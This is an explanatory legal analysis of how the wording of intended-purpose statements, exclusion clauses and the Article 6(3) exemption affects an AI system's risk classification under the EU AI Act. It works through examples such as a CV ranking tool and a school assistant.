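# How the wording of technical documentation can steer an AI system's risk classification

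## How a provider's description sets an AI system's legal risk category

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), in force since 1 August 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Most of its duties fall on the provider, the body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. How heavy those duties are depends on the system's legal category, which depends largely on what the provider writes about the system in the manual, brochures and technical file.

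Under the AI Act, the same program can fall into different risk categories depending on its intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. Suppose a program ranks documents by how closely they match a reference text. If one provider sells it to recruiters for sorting CVs against a job advertisement, it is a high-risk AI system, the category that carries the Act's main duties. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as a standard example. If another provider sells the same program to purchasing departments for sorting suppliers' brochures against a specification, the high-risk duties do not apply.

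Basing a system's legal risk category on the purpose its provider describes is usually sensible, because sorting brochures puts fewer people at risk than sorting job applicants. Problems arise when recruiters use a tool described as being for purchasing, and the provider expected them to.

### The categories and the two routes to high risk

The Commission's overview distinguishes four levels. At the top stand nine prohibited practices, among them social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025; the ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. High-risk systems come next: providers may sell them, but only if they meet requirements on matters such as risk management. Below them are systems with transparency duties, such as marking synthetic content, and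 then everything else, which the Act leaves alone apart from encouraging voluntary codes. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, count only three levels, because some legal scholars deny that the transparency group is a separate one. They also draw the obvious conclusion from the design: if obligations grow with the category, providers have a reason to seek a lower one. (General-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and go into many different systems, have a chapter of their own.)

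A system can become high-risk in two ways. The European Commission's *Article 6* page shows the rule as worded before the July 2026 amendments.

Article 6(1) covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, if two conditions are met. First, the provider must intend the system as a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or the system must itself be such a product. Second, that law must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which someone other than the manufacturer checks before sale that the product meets the legal requirements. The Commission gives the example of an AI application in robot-assisted surgery.

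The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, and a recital adds that the provider determines this purpose. Systems used solely for convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation, in ways unrelated to safety, fall outside the definition. However, a component whose failure would endanger health and safety qualifies whatever its intended purpose. The same sentence of the law therefore combines a purpose-based test, which depends on what the provider says the product is for, with something close to a capability-based test, which depends on what the product can foreseeably do. A provider that describes a component as a "comfort function" in the technical documentation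 cannot avoid the classification this way if a fault in the component can injure someone.

Article 6(2) sets only one condition for classifying a system as high-risk, which is that its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The provider may still declare such a system not high-risk under Article 6(3) if its task is narrow, preparatory or otherwise minor. This exemption doesn't cover systems that perform profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person.

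The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe classification as the provider's responsibility, under the supervision of market surveillance authorities, which check products already on the market. No authority approves the classification in advance. For systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those inside very large online platforms, the supervisor is mostly the AI Office, part of the Commission.

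Under Article 25, a buyer who changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. In the example, a staffing agency would take on these duties by feeding CVs into the purchasing tool. A narrow purpose statement therefore keeps the original provider's system out of the high-risk category and shifts the legal burden to a customer who ignores the statement.

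### The documents and their readers

Six kinds of document matter for what follows, and they have different audiences.

| Document | Main readers | Bearing on the category |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | Deployers, the bodies that use the system in their work | Part of the legal definition of intended purpose |
| Sales material | Prospective buyers | Part of the same definition |
| Technical documentation | National authorities and notified bodies | Part of the same definition; compulsory for high-risk systems |
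| Exemption assessment | National authorities, on request | Gives the provider's reasons for using Article 6(3) |
| Registration entry | Authorities and the public, through an EU database | Shows that the provider has used Article 6(3) |
| Model card | Developers who build on a model, researchers, the public | Absent from the definition, though arguably a "statement" by the provider |

A developer publishes a model card with an AI model to state its uses, limits and test results. The provider must also write the exemption assessment before the system goes on the market, but only has to show it to an authority that asks. The registration entry would prompt an authority to ask, and the European Union's amending regulation shortened that entry by two items to cut costs.

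The lower the risk category a provider chooses, the less documentation there is that could reveal a wrong choice. A high-risk system comes with a full technical file, while a system that its provider has exempted comes with an assessment and a database entry. If the provider concludes that the system's purpose is not in Annex III at all, Article 6(4) requires neither, because it applies only to systems "referred to in Annex III".

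Outsiders also rarely read the documentation before a system is sold. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones can currently require assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation officially designated to carry out conformity assessments. Providers of recruitment, credit or education software assess their own systems. For products under Annex I, the relevant product law sets the procedure. Some of these laws let a manufacturer skip the outside body if it has applied harmonised standards, the official technical norms that create a presumption of compliance. The amended Article 43(3) keeps this option only for manufacturers that have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Most of those standards do not exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, lists only one as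 published, on quality management.

### What applies when, and on whose reading

The duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for Annex I systems from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The amending regulation postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready.

A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. If even one unit is on the market by then, the exemption covers the whole type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Because the high-risk rules do not apply yet, there is no enforcement record on high-risk classification, and the exemption will probably keep the number of cases low for some time after December 2027.

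Guidance is late as well. The Commission missed the 2 February 2026 deadline that Article 6(5) set for publishing classification guidelines. Duball, in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reports that the delay helped the case for postponing the duties themselves, as more than 110 EU businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, citing the absence of guidance and standards. The Commission published its draft on 19 May 2026 and later extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July. According to Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, the Commission has said it will adopt the final text by the end of 2026, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gives the same schedule. By early December no final version had appeared.

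The guidelines will not be binding even in their final version, and the draft leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union. However, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national market surveillance authorities to follow the guidelines. The Commission may still revise the draft, so any statement about what they require is provisional.

### A real limit, avoision and a false statement

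Under-classification means placing a system in a lower category than its real function or use warrants, whether or not on purpose. Some of it will be honest error, since the categories are new and the guidance is unfinished. A description that leads to a lower category may also be accurate and the category correct. Even when the category is too low, the provider may not have lied. The document-sorting program can illustrate these possibilities.

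Suppose a provider sells a ranking tool only to purchasing departments, tunes it to product specifications, and builds in a check that rejects CVs. The provider states in the manual that the tool is not for recruitment, and it does not work for that purpose. The lower risk category is correct because the design enforces the stated limit. The law has then had a practical effect, since a product that could have ranked job applicants no longer can.

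The same provider might not run this check. Its manual, contract and website all say that the tool is for business documents and not for CVs. It knows from its support requests that a good share of its customers are staffing agencies, but does nothing about it. Its documents still accurately state what it offers the tool for. This is avoision, conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion that keeps to the letter of a rule but defeats its aim. It is arguable whether the provider does keep to the letter here. Under the draft guidelines, contradictions between an exclusion and the rest of the provider's presentation matter, but this presentation contains none.

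A false statement in the technical documentation is a simpler case. If a provider writes that it never designed or tested a program for recruitment, but development records show that engineers trained it on CVs at a recruiter's request, the statement is unlawful under any reading of the Act.

The three cases call for different evidence. An inspector can confirm the real limit by running the product. Comparing the documents with the product or the company's records exposes the false statement. Neither check reveals avoision, because the documents are accurate but incomplete. Only evidence of how customers use the system shows the problem.

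### The 2025 taxonomy of avoision

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives the fullest account of how firms might do this under the AI Act. In computer security, red teaming means attacking a system to find its weak points, and the paper applies this approach to the Act. It lists only behaviours that comply with the letter of the Act, run against its intent, and make economic sense for the firm, for instance by lowering compliance costs.

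The paper sorts the behaviours into tiers by how much of the Act the firm escapes. In the scope tier, a firm arranges for the Act not to apply, either because its product is not an "AI system" or because it has too little connection with the EU market. In the exemptions tier, a firm fits itself into one of the Act's exemptions, such as those for open-source software and scientific research. In the categories tier, a firm accepts that the Act applies but aims for a lighter class of AI, of risk, or of operator (the Act's word for roles such as provider and deployer). The Article 6(3) exemption seems to belong in this last tier despite its name, since a system that qualifies for it is still covered by the Act but changes class.

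Their example of a "human veneer" belongs to the scope tier. The Act defines an AI system as machine-based and "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". A firm could put a person between the software and the decision, then argue that the software only gives advice and so has no autonomy and is not an AI system. The risk would remain, because people tend to rely too heavily on such advice. Firms may plausibly try this, but the legal argument looks weak because the same definition lists "recommendations" among the outputs of an AI system. Under the draft guidelines, as the law firm Arthur Cox summarises them, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. A provider therefore could not use it to get a lower category, but could still argue that its software is not an AI system.

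In 2025, Yew and colleagues found "little documentation of avoision in the wild" under the Act, and supported many of their hypotheses with precedents from other fields. Seed producers responded to EU rules on genetically modified organisms by altering crops with radiation and chemicals, which produced similar plants that the rules did not cover. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption from international whaling rules. Chrysler designed a 2001 car so that it counted as a light truck under US environmental rules. These cases are good evidence that firms and governments exploit definitions when they benefit from doing so, but they don't show how often AI providers will. The seed producers and Chrysler also had to change their products, whereas an AI provider may need to change only a paragraph of its documentation.

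One of their precedents also shows a weakness in the first criterion. Several defendants invoked US patent law's exemption for experimental use to cover activities that made them money, and they lost. Conduct that seems to comply with the letter of the law may turn out to be a plain breach once a court has ruled. No court has yet ruled on Article 6, so for now, calling a practice avoision under the AI Act is partly a prediction of how a court would rule.

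Gasiola and colleagues make a similar prediction based on the Act's concept of risk, also without an observed case. Article 6(3) depends on whether a system poses a "significant risk of harm", but they found no specific method for calculating risk in the Commission's documents, from the original impact assessment to its 2025 guidelines. If the choice of method stays with providers, they expect that a provider could adjust the features that count in the measurement until the result falls below the threshold, which they call risk hacking.

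## Purpose statements: naming, omitting and excluding uses

A provider can often reach a lower risk category more easily by choosing how to word its system's purpose than by adjusting a risk calculation. It can name one use outside Annex III, avoid naming any specific use, or list the high-risk uses and rule them out. No authority has yet ruled on any of these wordings, so any account of their effects is a prediction based on the text of the Act and the European Commission's draft guidelines.

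### What counts as the intended purpose

The definition of "intended purpose" in Article 3(12), as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* reproduces it, begins with "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The buyer's plans do not count, so if a school buys a chatbot to mark essays, marking is not the chatbot's intended purpose unless the provider intends it too.

The purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use", so the provider has to state not only a technical function such as "generates text" but also who will use the system, where and on whom. These details usually decide whether Annex III applies.

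Under the definition, the intended use is the one "specified in the information supplied by the provider", so an authority need not prove what the managers privately had in mind. The drawback is that a plan the provider never put into words seems to fall outside the definition, even if the customer list makes it obvious.

The definition ends by listing where this information can appear: the instructions for use, "promotional or sales materials and statements", and the technical documentation. The published text has no comma after "materials", so "promotional or sales" may also describe "statements", in which case only promotional or sales statements would count. The Commission's draft quotes the definition with a comma there, which makes "statements" a separate category, broad enough to include a support engineer's email to a customer.

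Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. A use can therefore be predictable without being intended. This matters because Article 6(2) classifies systems by their intended purpose. Foreseeable misuse matters mainly after classification, when Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess its risks. A provider whose wording keeps its system out of the high-risk category does not have to make that assessment.

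### Naming one narrow use

The simplest wording names a single task that Annex III does not list. Under the draft guidelines, a system whose intended purpose includes no listed use "cannot be classified as high-risk" under Article 6(2). (The Commission notes that two entries in Annex III, on remote biometric identification and on emergency calls, do not follow the usual "intended to be used" formula.)

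In the draft's credit-scoring example, a system that rates companies from their balance sheets and financial statements is not high-risk as long as the provider does not intend it to evaluate the finances of natural persons. This holds even when a lender checks an owner who is backing the company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary of the credit. Sole traders are harder to classify. The draft counts them as natural persons, but it also gives the example of a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business and is not high-risk because it uses only business data. In that case the wording alone does not determine the classification, since an inspector could check which data the system uses.

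A narrow description fails if a listed use is in fact one of the system's purposes, even if it is not the only or main one. It also fails if the provider has merely divided the product up. The Commission would treat several AI systems that jointly influence a decision about an individual as one system, and it extends this approach to AI agents that work through linked actions. Describing the buyer narrowly does not help either. Annex III's entries on public authorities also cover private firms acting on their behalf, so they still apply if a provider sells only to an authority's contractors.

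An honest provider loses sales by wording the purpose statement narrowly. If the statement covers only company lending, the provider cannot advertise the product to consumer lenders. It loses much less if consumer lenders will find the product anyway. Yew and colleagues hypothesize that providers will have reason to be "unimaginative" about what customers might do, since a short list of intended uses reduces testing and makes it easier for responsibility to pass to someone else. They cite no provider that has done this.

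### Naming no use in particular

A provider can also describe its product as an assistant for any kind of work, without mentioning the subjects listed in Annex III. It could then argue that it never specified a high-risk use.

The Commission's draft rejects this argument. Under the draft, providers should describe the system's functions and envisaged uses with "no ambiguity". If the documents present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. The relevant documents include contracts, terms of service and usage policies, none of which Article 3(12) names.

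The rule would close much of a route that Yew and colleagues described a year earlier. In their case study, a firm labels an education product as a general-purpose AI model, with education as one of its many uses, because such models carry fewer duties than high-risk systems. They thought this might already be happening, and pointed to technologies that companies describe as general but also turn into education products. This is about the closest the evidence comes to an observed case, and it doesn't show why the companies used both descriptions. The label would probably not avoid the high-risk duties now, because a school that buys a chat product with a login page and a text box is buying an AI system, whatever model runs underneath, and the draft applies to the system.

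The Commission's position is also open to challenge, because it uses foreseeability to decide what a provider intended, although Article 3(13) treats foreseeable use outside the stated purpose as misuse. A provider could argue in court that the Commission has turned misuse into intended use. The likely reply is that an invitation to use a product for anything is itself information about its intended use, and that foreseeability only separates the serious possibilities from the remote ones. This reply is convincing for a product advertised with "ask it anything", but less so for one whose brochure describes a broad office tool and gives twenty examples, none of them in Annex III.

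If the rule survives, a general-purpose assistant without stated limits will be high-risk by default. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) had already described the resulting choice for companies that build platforms for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Such a company can restrict the intended purpose "contractually and technically", for instance by excluding employment, credit and healthcare, or it can design for the strictest category it can foresee. Most will presumably prefer the restriction, and a contractual restriction costs far less than a technical one.

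### Excluding the high-risk uses

An exclusion clause, usually found in the terms of service or a usage policy, forbids customers from using the product for purposes such as recruitment, credit decisions or grading. It resembles a health app's disclaimer that the app is not for diagnosis.

Under the Commission's draft, an exclusion can keep a system out of the high-risk category, but the limits must be clear, concrete and coherent across all the provider's materials. Stating the exclusion is not enough if the provider's "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" in effect provides for or promotes the excluded use. For example, a clause against screening job applicants would fail if the provider's website showed a recruiter shortlisting candidates with the product.

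The law firm Gowling WLG (2026) therefore advises companies to align their marketing, product and legal statements. A company can do this by making the product match the exclusion or by removing the recruiter from its website. The draft's general principles require only consistent description. They do not require the provider to block the excluded use, look for it or enforce its own terms. Nannini and colleagues' phrase "contractually and technically" is stricter in this respect than the Commission's text.

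Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, recommends a more demanding standard, in which purpose statements are precise enough to test and specify the target population, the constraints on deployment and the explicitly non-intended uses. He also wants safeguards in the product that show users its limits. An inspector can test "the assistant refuses to grade pupils' work" in a few minutes, but nobody can test "not for high-stakes decisions". Ferrario's proposal is conceptual, and he has not tried it on real documentation.

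### Stated purpose and actual use

The case is harder when a provider excludes recruitment in every document but recruiters use the product anyway. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) say it is unsettled whether the provider's statement is then enough, or whether authorities may look beyond it to how people use the system. They argue that the question is pressing for agents because an adaptable system has no obvious context of use when it goes on sale. They welcome the draft guidelines as "much-needed clarity". The draft clarifies how to read a vague or contradictory presentation, but it contains little guidance on a consistent exclusion that customers ignore.

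Gowling WLG reads the draft to mean that disclaimers and narrow descriptions do not help a provider if the system "is realistically going to be used for high-risk purposes". The draft does not go that far. It says an exclusion fails when the provider's own presentation promotes the excluded use, and it mentions foreseeability only in connection with broad descriptions. Elsewhere the Commission equates "intended to be used" with the purpose "as defined by the provider", and adds that the provider must classify the system before it goes on the market, when there is no actual use to examine. The July 2026 amendments also support this narrower reading, because they put an explicit foreseeability test in the new ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images but not in Article 6(2).

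Under the present text, the provider has the better argument, but actual use can still matter as evidence. If recruiters write in for help and the support team explains how to rank candidates, those replies are arguably "statements" by the provider that contradict the exclusion. Leaving the emails unanswered is safer for the provider than helping. An authority might also argue that a company which knowingly goes on selling to staffing agencies has positioned its product for them. That stretches the Commission's phrase "product positioning", but a court might accept it.

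There are still good reasons to start from the provider's words, such as legal certainty. A company has to know its duties before it sells a product, and a test based on later use could make a lawful product unlawful because of how others use it.

A provider can only test for uses it has defined. The Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that accuracy presupposes a standard for correct output. The maker of an essay-marking tool can compare its marks with those of experienced teachers, but the maker of an assistant that might mark essays, rank job applicants or assess asylum claims would need a separate standard and separate data for each use. Ferrario warns that for generative systems, whose intended use is vague, the burden of documentation "may easily become prohibitive".

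These reasons are strongest for a developer that hands over its software and has no further access to it. They are weaker for a company that runs its assistant as an online service, because the company could often recognise a batch of CVs and refuse to rank them. Article 3(12) does not distinguish between the two.

### When the customer becomes the provider

If the exclusion holds and a customer uses the system for a listed purpose anyway, the provider's high-risk duties can pass to the customer for modifying the system's purpose. This could happen to a staffing agency that feeds CVs into a purchasing tool, for example. The rule, Article 25(1)(c), also covers general-purpose systems. The rest of Article 25(1) imposes the same duties on anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

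Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, says these provisions could be a "massive time bomb" because companies might become providers of high-risk systems without noticing. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but someone at a customer's company starts screening CVs with it. According to the article, this would change the system's purpose for that company.

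It is unclear whether one employee can "modify" a purpose that, by definition, the provider sets in its own documents. Under Article 3(13), use against the instructions already counts as misuse. A personnel department that sends every application through Copilot as a matter of policy looks much more like a new provider than an employee who tries it once does. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify when such use makes someone a new provider.

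The customer also has a defence if the provider's own brochures promoted CV screening. Under the draft, that use was part of the intended purpose from the start, so the customer has not changed it and the duties stay with the original provider. This gives customers a good reason to keep the sales material and providers a good reason to revise it.

When the purpose changes, the first provider is no longer considered the system's provider under Article 25(2). The European Union's amending regulation requires it to cooperate closely with the new provider, which includes handing over technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. However, Article 25(2) does not apply if the first provider has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one.

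Read literally, the exemption is too broad. It disapplies the whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the first provider from its role, so a careful provider might remain responsible alongside its customer. But the exemption also states that the provider "therefore does not fall under the obligation to cooperate", which suggests that lawmakers meant to remove only that duty. Gardhouse and colleagues read it that way too.

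On that reading, one clear sentence excluding a use both supports the lower category and removes the provider's duty to help a customer who ignores it. The provider does not have to make the excluded use any harder, and a technical block would bring it no further benefit under Article 25. The exemption may also apply in cases where the sentence is not enough to support the lower category, because "clearly specified" seems an easier test to meet than the coherence across all materials that the draft requires for classification.

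One argument for the exemption is that without it, any customer could force a small developer into costly cooperation by using the system in a way the developer had asked it not to. A clear exclusion also warns customers. Those who take the law seriously will see that they cannot document a system whose developer owes them no information, and will probably look for another product. Less careful customers will carry on, and then neither company will have documented the high-risk use. Gardhouse and colleagues cite experience from the United States, where software providers have in some settings shifted risk management onto end users, and warn that this undermines risk management when those users lack practical control. Their example comes from cybersecurity policy, but the exemption shifts responsibility in the same way.

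Nannini and colleagues leave more responsibility with the original provider. In their view, Article 25 moves the classification question downstream, but the original provider must still define the system's purpose and assess foreseeable misuse. However, the duty to assess misuse comes from Article 9, which covers only high-risk systems, so it does not bind a provider whose system was never high-risk. Nannini and colleagues also mention Article 25(4), which requires suppliers of systems and components used in a high-risk system to agree in writing on the help they will give. That paragraph has no exemption for suppliers that clearly excluded high-risk use, but it is unclear whether a customer who has repurposed a product against its terms could rely on it.

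### One school assistant, four wordings

Suppose a company sells schools a language-model assistant with a text box where teachers can type or paste anything. Annex III lists four uses in education: deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing the appropriate level of education, and detecting prohibited behaviour by students. The software is the same in every row of the table.

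| What the company writes | Likely category under the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Marks essays and proposes a grade for the teacher to confirm" | High-risk | Names a listed use, the evaluation of learning outcomes |
| "Drafts lesson plans and worksheets" | Not high-risk | Names only unlisted uses |
| "One assistant for everything your school does" | High-risk | Broad presentation without limits |
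| The same slogan, with all four listed uses excluded in the terms of service and a teacher on the website praising how fast it marks | High-risk | The website promotes what the terms exclude |

The teacher's confirmation in the marking version does not affect the classification, because human involvement does not change what a system is for. The company could still try to claim the Article 6(3) exemption for minor tasks, but it is doubtful that this covers a tool that evaluates individual pupils.

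If the marketing department adds "worksheets matched to what each pupil has learned" to the lesson-planning version, the assistant arguably has to evaluate learning outcomes to match the worksheets, which would make it high-risk. Without that addition, the system stays out of the high-risk category even if a teacher pastes in thirty essays and asks for marks. The company did not present its product as broadly applicable, so the rule on broad descriptions does not cover it, and this use counts as misuse or as a change of purpose by the school.

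The company names no listed use in its slogan about "everything your school does", but marking is among the first things a teacher would try. It would be hard to deny that this use was reasonably foreseeable.

The last version is the easiest to fix. The company deletes the teacher's praise, replaces the slogan with a list of permitted tasks, and repeats the exclusion in the manual, the contract and the sales presentation. Under the draft, the system then probably leaves the high-risk category, although it marks essays as well as before. A competitor might instead train its assistant to refuse marking requests and test that it does. The draft puts both products in the same category, even though only the competitor has imposed a real limit. If the first company knows that teachers will go on marking with its product, it has engaged in avoision, conduct that falls between lawful avoidance and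 unlawful evasion.

If teachers keep marking with the first company's product, the school may be the new provider of a high-risk system. It would then need technical documentation for a language model it did not build and cannot inspect, from a company with no duty to cooperate. Data protection law has a precedent for this transfer of responsibility. Yew and colleagues report that Microsoft deflected responsibility for giving students information about their data by arguing that the students' school was the data controller, the body that answers for the processing under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

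## The exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

A provider whose purpose statement names a use in Annex III can still try to keep its system out of the high-risk category through the Article 6(3) exemption. For example, it can accept that its software is for recruitment but argue that the software does only a minor part of the recruiting. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so no provider has had to rely on the exemption. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below are hypothetical and come from the European Commission's draft guidelines.

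### How Article 6(3) works

Article 6(3), as the European Commission reproduces it, begins with a general standard. A system covered by Annex III is not high-risk if it "does not pose a significant risk of harm" to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The standard applies where the provider intends the system to do one of four things:

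- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment relevant to an Annex III use.

One condition is enough. However, a system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever condition it meets.

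The text leaves unclear whether a provider whose system meets a condition must also show that the risk is insignificant. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, it would not have to. They provide for "no separate or independent assessment" of risk, so if a system meets a condition, its risk may count as insignificant even if some risks remain. This would leave little room for the risk hacking that Gasiola and colleagues predicted, because a provider would have no risk calculation to adjust and would have to adjust the description of the task instead.

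The Commission wants the conditions read narrowly, because the exemption departs from rules that protect fundamental rights. It also wants each condition read together with the general standard that the system must not materially influence the decision. Recital 53 of the Act explains that a system meets this standard when it has no impact on the substance of a decision, and thereby on its outcome. A provider must therefore be able to demonstrate that a condition applies, not only that its wording fits.

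### What each condition lets through

The Commission's draft contains dozens of examples. The pairs below show how a small change in function can remove the exemption.

| Condition | Qualifies | Only sounds as if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Files visa documents into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" | Labels the documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving completed work | Corrects the grammar of a finished asylum decision | Adds legal or factual grounds that the official did not state |
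| Detecting patterns | Flags grades that depart from a teacher's usual pattern | Looks for deviations in hiring decisions and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics |
| Preparatory task | Gives a benefits official references to the relevant legal provisions | Answers the official's legal questions about a particular person's application |

A narrow procedural task can include sorting, as long as the categories are fixed and the system makes no value judgement. Software that sorts school applications by the grade the child is applying for can be exempt, but not if it scores or ranks them or hides some from the reader. A system can also lose the exemption without assessing applicants. A program that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications is exempt, but one that works out the necessary qualifications itself is not. The Commission reasons that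 job descriptions can strongly influence who gets the job, and that a program trained on past recruitment may repeat its biases.

The Commission stresses that lawmakers chose the word "improve" and not "review" for the second condition. A person must already have completed the work and produced a result. The system may refine that result but not reach a materially different one, and its changes must not affect anyone's rights or their legal or economic position. In one example, managers finish their promotion reports, including the ratings, and a writing assistant then improves the language and flags possibly biased wording. This use qualifies, although the better writing may also make a report more persuasive.

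The condition on decision patterns allows the system a larger role, because its findings may lead a person to change a decision. The system must make its comparison after the human assessment, and it may not propose a new assessment based on criteria inferred from earlier assessments. The reviewer must re-examine the evidence behind the original decision, so the system should explain each discrepancy it flags.

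The two examples in the table are hard to reconcile. The Commission treats the hiring tool as high-risk because it profiles the recruiters, but the grading tool also follows individual teachers over time, and the consistency of their marking is arguably an aspect of their performance at work. Another example in the draft avoids this problem by using anonymised data to audit past hiring decisions. Removing the names limits what the product can do in a way that merely calling it "quality assurance" does not.

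Whether a task is preparatory depends on its role in the process and how close it comes to the final human decision. General background information qualifies, but a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case does not. A task can come early in the process and still fail to qualify. The draft describes a system that assesses whether a healthcare application needs an in-depth examination by an outside body. An official decides whether to forward the application before any examination takes place, but the system is high-risk because its preliminary assessment acts as a decisive step.

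### Verbs, summaries and human review

A provider could not reliably write its documentation from a list of verbs drawn from these examples, with "sorts" and "flags" treated as safe and "ranks" and "recommends" as risky. In the Commission's own examples, "flags" can describe either an exempt or a high-risk system. A system that flags incomplete forms so that an official can return them is exempt, but one that flags benefit claims for possible fraud is high-risk, even though a human case handler takes over from there, because the flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal.

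The phrase "highlights differences" is just as ambiguous. A program that compares an asylum seeker's statements and highlights where the wording differs loses the exemption if it also judges which differences matter or labels them as doubts about credibility. A manual could use the same phrase whether or not the program does this, so an inspector would have to look at the output.

The draft's treatment of summaries is its weakest point. The Commission exempts a system that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, provided that the official reviews the relevant information in the reports. But a summary leaves things out, and an omitted symptom could change the decision. The safeguard depends on the official reading the reports, which the provider does not control. The system also saves time mainly by reducing how much of the reports officials read.

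This is hard to reconcile with the draft's general position on human involvement. A provider cannot obtain the exemption simply by requiring a person to take part. The type and degree of involvement can only help to show that the system's task is procedural or preparatory, or that it improves work a person has already completed. In the draft's example of background checks on job applicants, a caseworker's review is formally part of the process, but the system's risk scores heavily influence who advances. The Commission discounts that review but relies on human review in the case of the medical summaries. One could defend the difference by arguing that a risk score evaluates a person and a neutral summary does not. That defence depends on the summary being neutral, which a provider can easily state but would need tests to establish.

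### Splitting a workflow into minor parts

A provider could also divide a high-risk system into modules and claim the exemption for each. But the Commission says that "split architectures are assessed as a whole", so a module that would qualify alone loses its exemption if the modules together materially influence a decision about an individual.

The draft's clearest example comes from border control. One module uses AI to calculate how often travellers on each route overstay in each season, and produces only aggregate statistics. A second module, a rules engine that is not AI, applies those statistics to named travellers and flags some for further checks. Neither module is high-risk alone, but together they assess the risk posed by individual people, so the combination is high-risk and cannot use the exemption.

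The same reasoning applies to an assistant that helps officials examine asylum claims. If it transcribes interviews and also assesses the evidence, the provider cannot exempt the transcription function or use it to exempt the whole assistant. A transcription tool that the authority puts into service independently may qualify for the exemption.

The Commission's test is whether the parts are "genuinely separable" and do not "structure or feed outputs that materially influence" an individual case. A literal reading would exclude almost everything from the exemption, since even an interview transcript feeds the decision on asylum. The wording presumably refers to material that goes into another module's evaluation, but the draft does not apply even that version consistently. A bank's AI system for estimating the risk of its loans for capital requirements stays outside the high-risk category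 even if another system uses its output to score borrowers, provided that the two really are different systems.

This is probably because calculating capital requirements is a purpose in its own right. That gives a provider that splits a system into modules a reason to find an independent purpose for each one, such as "document management" or "workforce statistics". Providers and market surveillance authorities would then have to decide case by case where one system ends and the next begins. This will be harder when the modules come from different companies, because no single company's documentation has to describe the whole.

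For AI agents, the draft contains two versions of the rule. Under one passage, agents count as a single system if their linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Another denies the exemption to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating that limit. Under this broader version, an agent that schedules job interviews might lose the exemption because it works alongside other agents, even though the draft exempts a stand-alone interview scheduler. The narrower version fits better with the rest of the guidelines, but the final text needs to make clear which one applies.

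### A CV tool, from parsing to ranking

Suppose a company sells recruiters a program that reads CVs in any format and puts names, degrees, job titles and dates into a searchable table. The company calls it a document parser. Annex III covers systems intended to analyse and filter job applications, so the parser is high-risk unless the exemption applies.

The Commission gives almost exactly this example and exempts it. (The draft describes organising CVs as a narrow procedural task but cites the point of Article 6(3) on preparatory tasks. Both conditions can apply to the same task, so the result does not change.)

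To be exempt, the parser must also not profile applicants. It processes their personal data automatically, but it does not seem to evaluate them, because copying a degree from a CV into a column involves no prediction or judgement. The parser as described is therefore exempt.

The company then adds a match score, which compares each CV with the job description, and ranks the applicants from best to worst. It changes the manual only to say that the program "organises applications for faster review". The program is now high-risk for two reasons. Its ranking influences who gets an interview, even though recruiters may override it. It also profiles the applicants, because the score evaluates their likely ability to do the job. Profiling alone would make the program high-risk, even if the company could show that recruiters ignored the score.

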